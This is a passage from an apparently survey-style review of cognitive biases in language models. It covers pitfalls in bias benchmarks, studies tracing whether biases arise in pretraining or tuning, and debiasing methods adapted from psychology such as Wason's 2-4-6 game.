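| Combined score (SemEval) | 15.9 | 10.1 | 50 | 27.5 |

Answering "valid" every time removes the belief gap and raises bias-penalised accuracy, even though the model no longer reasons at all. Both versions of the content effect get worse, because they also penalise a preference for one answer. Random guessing scores well on every measure of bias, and its combined score is almost twice that of the model that improved. This is because the combined score penalises the last few points of content effect so steeply that they outweigh 36 points of accuracy.

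Milder versions of these extreme cases occur in practice. When Lampinen and colleagues scored answers by their raw probability, without correcting for how likely a model was to produce each answer anyway, several models answered "valid" to every syllogism. Valentino and colleagues chose their steering strength by the ratio of accuracy to content effect. For Llama 3.1 8B with a few worked examples in the prompt, the setting with the best ratio raised it from 2.00 to 2.07 even though accuracy fell from 40.6% to 30.7%, further below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

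Reporting all four accuracies is safest because readers can calculate every other measure from them. Signal-detection analysis, which a later section covers, measures a model's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones separately from its general tendency to say "valid".

### How much of a score is chance

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, entered the contest and then examined its scoring. The first part had only 191 test items, or about 48 per cell, and accuracies measured on 48 items differ by chance. The content effect uses absolute differences, which never cancel, so a model with no bias still gets a positive score. If it has the same true accuracy a in every cell and there are N items per cell, its expected content effect is about

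200 · √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The formula treats each cell's accuracy as a normally distributed estimate. The difference between two of these estimates has a mean of zero and a variance of 2 · 100² · a(1 − a)/N, and the formula gives the average size of that difference. With 48 items per cell, an unbiased model that is right 98% of the time should show a content effect of about 2.3, which alone cuts its combined score to less than half that of a perfect system. Random guessing would show a content effect of about 8 and score around 16, instead of the 50 it would score with no content effect, so some of the scoring rule's faults are harder to see on a small test.

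When Kartáč and colleagues compared the contest entries for this part with simulated unbiased models, only four entries had a content effect too large to be due to chance. Their own system had an official content effect of 3.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 10.9. A single mistake can also change the ranking, because under the contest's formula one wrong answer on the 191 items lowers a perfect system's score from 100 to about 58.

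Reducing a content effect from 5 to 3 on a test of this size is therefore very weak evidence that the bias has shrunk. Using more items helps, as does comparing the result with the content effect that an unbiased model of the same accuracy would show by chance.

### Other ways to get a misleading number

Many early tests used the original problems of Kahneman, Tversky and Wason. Textbooks and web pages reprint these problems along with the usual mistake and the correct answer, so a model may have seen both in pretraining. It could then look unbiased by reciting the correct answer or look human by repeating the mistake, and its score would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. One check is to write new problems with the same structure but different people, numbers and settings, and compare the scores. A large difference suggests that the model remembers the originals. New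 problems also become less useful over time. Malberg and colleagues asked people not to train models on their published tests, but copies of a public dataset can still end up in a later model's training text.

Training a model to repeat its control answer can also be a mistake, because that answer may be wrong. Nobody knows the right share of a budget to spend on promotion, so an anchoring score of 0 means only that the anchor made no difference, and the model's budget may still be poor. In the test for the planning fallacy, which is a tendency to underestimate how long work will take, the treatment adds the fact that similar projects ran late. A sensible planner should change the estimate in response, so a model trained to stick to its control answer would learn the bias the developer wanted to remove.

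A formal answer key can contain errors. Kartáč and colleagues found that ten of their system's 21 errors on 500 of the contest's training items came from incorrect labels. The key marked one valid argument as invalid: all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so there are no birds that are not flightless. Most of the other errors came from sentences that have different meanings in traditional and modern logic, and only two were clear mistakes by the system. The organisers seem to have corrected the wrong labels before the final test. A model fine-tuned on the uncorrected items would have learned to reject some valid arguments.

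Results from a single prompt may not carry over to other wordings. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on scenarios at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with added background facts. More detail reduced availability bias by up to 14.9% but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances) by up to 8.8%. A developer who tested a fix on one short prompt could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the fix. Different test items can also reverse a result. Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of 0.41 in the same direction as in humans, while Kraishan, using other items and newer models, found the opposite direction.

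Refusals can also make a model look less biased. Knipper and colleagues sort responses into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and define resistance to bias as one minus the share of all responses that are biased. Suppose a model gives 40 biased and 60 unbiased answers to 100 questions, for a resistance of 0.60. After a fix, it refuses half the questions and gives 20 biased and 30 unbiased answers to the rest. Its resistance rises to 0.80, but 40% of its answers are still biased. Of the 20 models Malberg and colleagues tested, the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, had the lowest average bias and also failed to choose an option in 33% of cases.

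### What to record before intervening

- The raw answers to both versions of every item, with the signed and unsigned bias scores and the scores of a random guesser.
- For syllogisms, the accuracy in each of the four cells and the number of items in each.
- A confidence interval, and the score that an unbiased model of the same accuracy would get by chance.
- The share of refusals and unusable answers, counted separately.
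- Results for several wordings, and for new items that play no part in designing the fix.
- When comparing fine-tuned models, results from more than one training run, because chance in training can also shift a bias score.

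## Finding out which stage of training a bias came from

A finished model's answers can show that it has a bias, but not which stage of training produced it. Researchers trace a bias in four main ways. They compare a base model with its tuned version, repeat the tuning to see how much the bias varies by chance, swap the tuning data between two base models, or look for signs of the bias in the base model's activations. Every method requires access to the base model, and swapping also requires the tuning data. Companies rarely release either for their leading models, so nearly all of this research uses small open models.

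### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

The easiest method is to give the same test to the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for three biases. The first was the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both cases, because the second pair only multiplies both probabilities by four. Another was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The paper measured it by comparing models' judgments of arguments about real things with their judgments of arguments about invented ones, such as "zints". The last was the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes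 a similar but better one more popular.

The bias score here is how often a model picks a target option with the trigger minus how often it picks that option without it, so 90% and 70% give a score of 0.20. On the certainty effect and belief bias, every tuned model scored higher than its base model.

| Bias | GPT-3, base | GPT-3, tuned (text-davinci-003) | T5, base | T5, tuned (Flan-T5) | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned |
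|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases. Kraishan cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which tuning did the opposite, and the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

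A low bias score for a base model is also hard to interpret. The base GPT-3 chose the last option in almost every decoy question, whatever the options were, and if a model's answers don't depend on the content of a question, that content can't bias them. Among the GPT-3 models, bias on syllogisms rose along with accuracy. Itzhak and colleagues also scored base and tuned models differently. They compared the probabilities that base models gave to each possible answer, because those models kept replying with more questions, but they read the tuned models' choices from the generated text.

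One of their checks suggests that the usual test can miss a bias in a base model. They showed the base models the answer format with a few arbitrary choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to its tuned version's 0.29. Examples like these don't teach a preference for sure outcomes, so they probably brought out a tendency that Mistral already had.

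The comparison can also go wrong if researchers misidentify the bias. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned models on four simple biases. They found that the position of the options caused some effects that earlier researchers had attributed to a preference for common words, so studying word frequencies would not reveal the source of those effects.

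### How much of the difference is luck

Randomness in tuning can also shift a bias score. A number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the matrices that LoRA adds. Itzhak and colleagues began their 2025 study by measuring how much the seed affects bias scores.

They used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B, because the developers of both have published their training data and methods. They tuned each model on the dataset its developers had used, which was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, for OLMo and Flan, a collection of question-and-answer examples from more than 1,000 language tasks, for T5. Full tuning would have taken too much computation, so they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A single run still took five days for OLMo and ten for T5 on four graphics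 processors. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the results for 32 biases, the 30 from Malberg and colleagues plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

Some biases changed direction between runs. The three OLMo models scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, so a researcher who tested only one of them could have reported either the bias or its reverse. Their framing scores were all in the same direction, at 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the same models scored 45%, 46% and 45%.

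Averaging over seeds helped only partly. The averages had a correlation of 0.49 with the scores of the developers' own fully tuned OLMo, and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues also worked out how large a score must be to count. With 1,000 test items per version and a standard deviation of at most 1, the standard error of a difference is

√(2 · 1² / 1000) ≈ 0.045

and 1.96 times that is 0.088. They therefore treated any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as zero. By that rule, more than half of the 32 average scores for OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 were zero. The rule allows for chance in the test items but not for chance in training, which moved the status-quo score by 0.8 from one seed to another. Three seeds are therefore too few to trace many individual biases, although they may be enough to reveal an overall pattern.

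### Swapping the tuning data

The second step of the 2025 study was cross-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues also tuned each base model on the other's dataset, again with three seeds, which gave twelve models in all. If biases come from the tuning data, OLMo and T5 should become alike when tuned on the same dataset. If biases come from pretraining, the versions of OLMo should resemble each other whatever the dataset. Averages for three of the biases show both patterns:

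| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect and belief bias varied with the base model. Negativity bias, which gives bad information more weight than good, varied with the dataset, but its scores differed so much between seeds that this pattern may be due to chance.

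To judge all the biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points fell into groups. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping at random gave 0.014. An algorithm that looked for two groups without any labels did no better than the grouping by base model.

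They then repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had fully tuned from Llama-2 7B or Mistral 7B. Those teams used either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Grouping by base model again did better than grouping by tuning data, at 0.096 against 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining, and they write on the project's web page that fine-tuning "surfaced, not introduced" them.

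The evidence supports a weaker claim. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models that shared one. Models with different tuning data were about 4% further apart than models that shared it. Tuning data also had a small but statistically significant effect when the analysis treated each test scenario separately instead of averaging them for each bias.

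T5 and OLMo differ in more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger, reads its input and writes its output with separate parts of the network, and learned by filling gaps in text, whereas OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these could make their biases differ. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which makes the second comparison valuable. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the correct division would come up by chance one time in ten, too often to be significant by the usual 5% standard.

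LoRA tuning also changed the models less than their developers' tuning had. The developers' Flan-T5 scored 0.86 for status-quo bias and 0.90 for in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 on both. If the experiment understates the effect of tuning, it may also understate the effect of the tuning data. The six models from other teams avoid this problem because those teams used full fine-tuning.

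The hardest limitation to get around is that there is little evidence of bias in the base models. Itzhak and colleagues tabulated base scores for only the certainty effect and the two measures of belief bias. Five of the six scores did not differ significantly from zero, and the sixth was 0.09. On valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. They therefore inferred latent bias from the tuned models rather than observing it in the base models. Two base models might also react differently to the same training without either having had the bias before. A stricter test would be to pretrain the same model design on two different bodies of text and then tune both models in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive.

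### Looking inside the base model

Probing a base model's activations requires no retraining. Gupta and colleagues used this method in July 2026 to study biases induced by seven kinds of cue in five families of models. They first counted how often each model switched from the right answer to the cued one and how often it resisted.

| Model | Base: switched | Base: kept right answer | Tuned: switched | Tuned: kept right answer |
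|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

The raw counts overstate the difference, because a model can switch only on questions it first gets right, and the base models got far fewer right. Even so, Llama's base model switched in 0.3% of the cases counted here and its tuned version in 47%. Only Qwen's base model switched more often than its tuned version. Alibaba used instruction-tuned models to filter Qwen's pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the exception, but they could not test it.

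A base model might represent a cue internally without acting on it. This is hard to test because a probe has to learn from examples of both switching and resisting, and four of the base models hardly ever switched. Gupta and colleagues therefore used labels from the tuned models. They gave each base model the prompts on which its tuned version had switched or resisted, and recorded the activations at the last token. The difference between the average activations for the two groups of prompts gave them a direction. They then tested whether that direction could separate the groups on a dataset left out of the calculation.

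Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the "switched" group lies further along the direction than one from the "resisted" group. Chance is 0.5. The groups could separate even if the base model ignored the cues, because tuned models may switch more on certain kinds of question, such as hard ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the cues deleted and subtracted the resulting AUROC. For models other than Qwen, the remaining gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, and for Mistral it was not significant. Only an explicit suggestion, such as "I think the answer is C", produced a clear separation, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.54 when the suggestion was deleted.

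In the tuned models, the equivalent directions beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a three- to fivefold amplification, but the comparison is uneven because they did not subtract the effect of the questions from the tuned models' figures. They also tested OLMo-2 after each stage of its post-training. The base model gave up 5.3% of its correct answers for the cued one. After supervised instruction tuning, that share rose to 57.7%, the largest jump between any two stages. They concluded that tuning, more than pretraining, makes models susceptible to cues.

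### What the prompt's format hides

The July study gave the base models prompts prepared for the tuned models. In October, three of the same researchers showed in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) that this can hide a bias. They gave six base models multiple-choice questions formatted as a chat, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns. Four of the six hardly ever answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a bias to change.

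When the same questions came as plain text, the base models often followed cues. In chat format, tuning seemed to increase cue-following in four models, but in plain text the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. In plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six models. It raised the rate in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, but that rise was significant under only one of two ways of reading the model's answers.

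They also looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that let one token draw information from others. In three of the five models they searched, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue undid 69 to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%. They then copied part of the base model's weights for such heads into tuned models, and cue-following barely changed. So tuning had not created the behaviour in those weights, though it may have changed other parts of the network.

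Gupta and colleagues also brought out the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B by tuning the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. On chat prompts where a fully tuned model had followed the cue, this model did so 86 to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Tuning on 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. Even with no training, putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. The same texts without the chat roles had no such effect.

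These findings apply mainly to multiple-choice questions. When models answered in their own words, resetting the heads undid only about 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama. Gupta and colleagues also inferred most answers from the probabilities of the option letters. For base models in plain text, the inferred answers matched the ones the models wrote in only 60 to 93% of cases in the main comparison.

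### Whether the two accounts conflict

The cross-tuning study suggested that biases come from pretraining, whereas the July study of cues suggested that they come from tuning. The studies tested different biases. Most of the 32 in the cross-tuning study concern managers' decisions, while the July study tested cues that lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a bias grows when developers tune a base model, whereas Itzhak and colleagues measured whether the pattern of biases depends on the tuning data. A bias can grow a lot during tuning and still depend little on the data. For example, tuning on 200 code examples was enough to bring out cue-following.

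Both sets of results therefore fit the idea that pretraining leaves biases latent in a model and tuning brings them out. The evidence is better for cues, because the base models followed them in plain text and ordinary examples were enough to make a base model follow them in a chat. For decision biases, the evidence is the weak grouping by base model and a few cases such as Mistral's certainty effect. A base model's score of zero fits a latent bias and no bias equally well. To claim that a bias is latent, a researcher should be able to bring it out with a suitable format or with tuning data unrelated to the bias.

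Tuning also affects how strong a bias becomes. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. In 12 of 13 tests, a biasing cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after this stage than before it, and 11 of these increases were significant. In one pair of models from each family, they swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, in six middle layers. This moved each model 61 to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

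Meta's tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was clearly less susceptible to bias than Tulu-3, which the Allen Institute built from the same base model. With the right tuning, a developer may be able to keep a latent bias weak without changing the pretraining.

### Following a bias from stage to stage

Developers of open models increasingly publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can compare individual stages instead of only the base and tuned models. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four stages of OLMo 3 7B with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted a bias when the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 tries. These are not reasoning biases, because "monarch" is a good answer, but the same method would work for reasoning biases.

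Vo and colleagues then put each question in 30 everyday settings, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its favourite answer, and shallow if it did not. Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions in the base model, 10.8% after supervised tuning and 12.6% after the final stage. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then to 38.9%. Most deep bias therefore seems to come from pretraining, while tuning adds mostly shallow bias.

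Individual answers can change even when the total stays steady. The base model and the model after supervised tuning had the same favourite answer in 62% of the tuned model's deepest biases and 21% of its shallowest. Vo and colleagues occasionally found a likely source in the tuning data. When asked for a random number, the base model always answered 1, but the tuned model usually answered 42, and the tuning data include a reply that offers 42. They could trace only a small fraction of the biases this way and suspect that most come from patterns spread over many examples.

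Two models can also go through the same training stages and end up with different preferences. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options, which is not a reasoning bias either, in two versions of OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters. In the Instruct version, the preference jumped during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The Think version went through the same kind of stage, but its preference stayed close to the base model's throughout. The Instruct pairs ranked chat replies, while the Think pairs ranked the quality of reasoning. A developer who has traced a bias to a stage therefore still has to find out what in that stage's data caused it.

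All these studies treat pretraining as a single step. Itzhak and colleagues suggest measuring bias scores throughout pretraining, which could show whether a bias appears early, late or only once the model can do the task. This is practical, since a 2026 paper cited by Gupta and colleagues traces persona vectors (directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits) through pretraining. No one seems to have done this for reasoning biases yet.

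## What research on debiasing people offers

Psychologists can't rerun the upbringing that gave a person a bias, so most have gone straight to testing remedies. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016), building on a 1982 review by Baruch Fischhoff, sort these remedies by whether the researcher attributes the bias to the person or the task. The first kind gives people training, knowledge or tools, and the second changes how the task presents information or options. Several teams have now tried training and instructions on language models, with mixed results.

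### Warnings and counter-arguments

Fischhoff's review listed four strategies, in rising order of effort: warning people that a bias exists, telling them which way it pushes, giving them feedback on their own judgements, and coaching them at length. Early attempts had little success, especially warnings. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reported eight experiments in which almost all participants were too confident in their judgements, even after a warning that the tasks were hard.

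Telling people to be fair doesn't help much, perhaps because most people think they already are. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a more specific instruction in two experiments with 150 people, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impression of someone's personality. People told to consider the opposite of what they believed showed less bias than people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite is a definite task that people can do even if they see nothing wrong with their own judgement.

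Counter-arguments also reduce overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. They had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and rating their confidence. This brought confidence closer to accuracy, and a second experiment found that only the reasons against helped. The same approach reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts' estimates moved less towards a suggested number when they listed arguments against it. The anchor and the counter-arguments had additive effects, which suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's pull without removing it.

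Belief bias is harder to reduce. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports three experiments with syllogisms. In two of them, people still favoured believable conclusions after reading instructions that stressed that a valid conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises. In the third, elaborate instructions that did not mention necessity reduced the bias. An earlier experiment by Newstead, Pollard, Evans and Allen had found that instructions about necessity helped. The overall evidence is that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

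Whether training appears to remove a bias can also depend on how people give their answers. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, participants learned the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable averages. Afterwards they showed no belief bias when they explained in writing how strong an argument was, but they still showed it when they rated its strength on a scale.

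### One session of training

Even experts often fail to apply their skills to unfamiliar problems. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors show the same framing effect as untrained patients when they choose between treatments. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, review this evidence and then test whether a single training session has a general and lasting effect.

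Participants took a test of three biases, then either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. They took a second version of the test right after the training and a third online, eight or twelve weeks later. The video explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The game did the same, but also drew players into biased decisions, told them how biased they had been and gave them practice. One experiment covered the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and confirmation bias. The other covered judging by resemblance, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring. Across both experiments, 481 people finished the training and 388 finished the follow-up.

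| Training | Fall in bias score immediately | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

For confirmation bias alone, the game's effect was 1.09 standard deviations immediately and 0.58 after eight weeks, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias tested, but players had still improved on the other three at follow-up. The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases, which is partly a separate skill from avoiding them. In the first experiment, its viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this, compared with 59 for the players, but they were more biased in their own answers.

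Neither experiment had a group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests several times. The game's advantage over the video is firmer evidence, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other.

People might also use their training only when a test reminds them of it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier et al. (2019) gave 290 graduate students a game-based session on confirmation bias. In one of their courses, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was part of a study. Some trained before the case and others after it, depending on their timetable. Those who trained first were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted the initial hypothesis. According to *Debiasing Your Decisions*,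 a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, the effect was as strong in students who had trained at least 43 days earlier as in those who had trained 11 days earlier. This is good evidence of transfer, although it concerns one bias and one decision.

### Changing the task

Sometimes it is easier to change how a decision is presented than to change how a person reasons. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 saves only about 0.94. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that consumers see this more easily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. In another study they cite, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu shot when an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than when it gave them a link to book one.

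Such changes are cheap and need no effort from the person, but each tends to improve only one kind of decision and leaves the person as biased as before. The equivalent for a language model is to edit the input, for example by deleting an irrelevant number before the model reads it. This works only when someone has anticipated what would trigger the bias.

### Wason's number game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough translation of this research to language models. It uses a game that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. But the rule was any three increasing numbers. A triple such as 1-2-3, which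 breaks the guess but fits the rule, would have shown that the guess was wrong.

Wason measured confirmation bias by comparing how often people tested triples that broke their current guess at the rule with how often they tested triples that fitted it. Six of his 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt. They had tested 1.79 triples that broke their guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

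Jhaveri and colleagues generated new rules, such as "all odd" and "descending", and chose starting triples that fitted four rules at once. In each game, the model stated a guess and then tested a triple, 45 times. It learned whether each triple fitted but not whether its guesses were right, and it succeeded if any of them was. The eleven "models" are eight models, because Alibaba's three Qwen3 models played both with and without thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. With a plain prompt, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model made more compatible than incompatible tests.

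The researchers then tried two instructions that had helped people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. Dual-Goal calls triples that fit the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and asks for a rule describing each group. A triple that contradicts the model's guess about DAX then helps it work out the MED rule.

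In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the model starts from 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. With the plain prompt, the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, and keeps its guess. With Dual-Goal, it makes the same guess but tests 2-4-6, learns that this also fits the hidden rule, and switches to the right rule.

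The table gives simple averages of the models' scores. The ratio is the number of incompatible tests per compatible test.

| Prompt | Thinking: found the rule | Thinking: ratio | No thinking: found the rule | No thinking: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the two instructions raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but only the six thinking models are included in that figure. For the five models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, Dual-Goal made results slightly worse, and neither significantly changed the ratio. These models write only about ten words per turn, so they have little room to consider an alternative before answering.

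Models without thinking also had a higher average ratio than thinking models with the plain prompt, although they found the rule less than half as often. Some of their incompatible tests may have been accidental, since a model that can't reliably tell whether a triple fits its guess will sometimes test one that doesn't. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare the two groups, although within each group, models with a higher ratio tended to find the rule more often.

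### When a positive test is the right test

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a bias. It fails in Wason's game because the hidden rule is broader than the guesses people make. If the rule is narrower than the guess, only a test that fits the guess can refute it. Suppose the rule is "all prime numbers" and the guess is "contains a prime". Any triple without a prime gets a "no", as the guess predicts, so it cannot refute the guess. The triple 2-4-6 contains a prime but also gets a "no", which refutes the guess.

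Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But their test set includes both of these rules, as well as narrow ones such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". On the five rules about number properties, which include the narrow ones, Dual-Goal lowered success in four of the six thinking models. This is only weak evidence that the objection matters here, because there were only 25 games per model on these rules and Think-in-Opposites caused no such drop.

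Another experiment raises more doubt about the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 thinking models a list of twelve possible rules and told them that all were equally likely, so good hunches gave no advantage. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled the ratio for the two larger models, which could already solve most of the games, but one model's success rose by only two points and the other's did not rise. The smallest model's success rose from 69% to 78%. Some of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore have come from thinking up better rules.

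### Training the instruction into the model

Users have to add the Think-in-Opposites instruction to every prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent. They recorded the tests a model made with the instruction, then used LoRA to train a model to make those tests when given only the plain prompt. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, or itself under different instructions. The training set had 72,000 turns from 1,600 games, and none of its rule groups appeared in the final test.

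They also tested whether the training carried over to the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children work out causes. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to figure out which objects matter and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. The training included nothing about objects or machines. The percentages below are success rates for models in thinking mode.

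| Task and model | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites prompt | Plain prompt after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules, Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| Number rules, Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 64% |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 40% | 34% |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-32B | 57% | 86% | 77% |

On number rules, fine-tuning worked about as well as the prompt, although the smaller model's gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). On the Blicket test, the larger model kept much of the benefit, while the smaller model's two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

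When the 8B model learned from the 32B model instead of from itself, its success on number rules rose to 59%. But it reached 44% just by imitating the 32B model under the plain prompt, with no significant change in its ratio of tests. More than half of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model rather than from learning to look for counterexamples.

In the last test, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models hard competition mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and asked it to try again, up to five times. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the fine-tuned 8B model eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. On a harder set, BeyondAIME, it solved 40%, compared with 30%. Both gains were statistically significant. The 32B model's gains were smaller and could be due to chance. Accuracy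 on easier school mathematics fell by at most two percentage points.

The fine-tuning carried over to mathematics in the small model and to the Blicket test in the large one, but neither model improved significantly on both. The mathematics test also differs from confirmation bias because the model already has the information that its answer is wrong. The gain may therefore reflect a greater tendency to try something different rather than a tendency to doubt its own ideas.

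Jhaveri and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, so their study can't show where confirmation bias comes from. But a short instruction improved the thinking models' tests, so those models already had much of the necessary ability and did not use it unprompted.

### Other methods borrowed from psychology

Hills (2025) proposes a much simpler prompt in *Could you be wrong*. After the model answers, the user asks "could you be wrong?" Hills draws on research in which people made an estimate, considered why it might be wrong, and then made a second one. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did for people who simply estimated twice.

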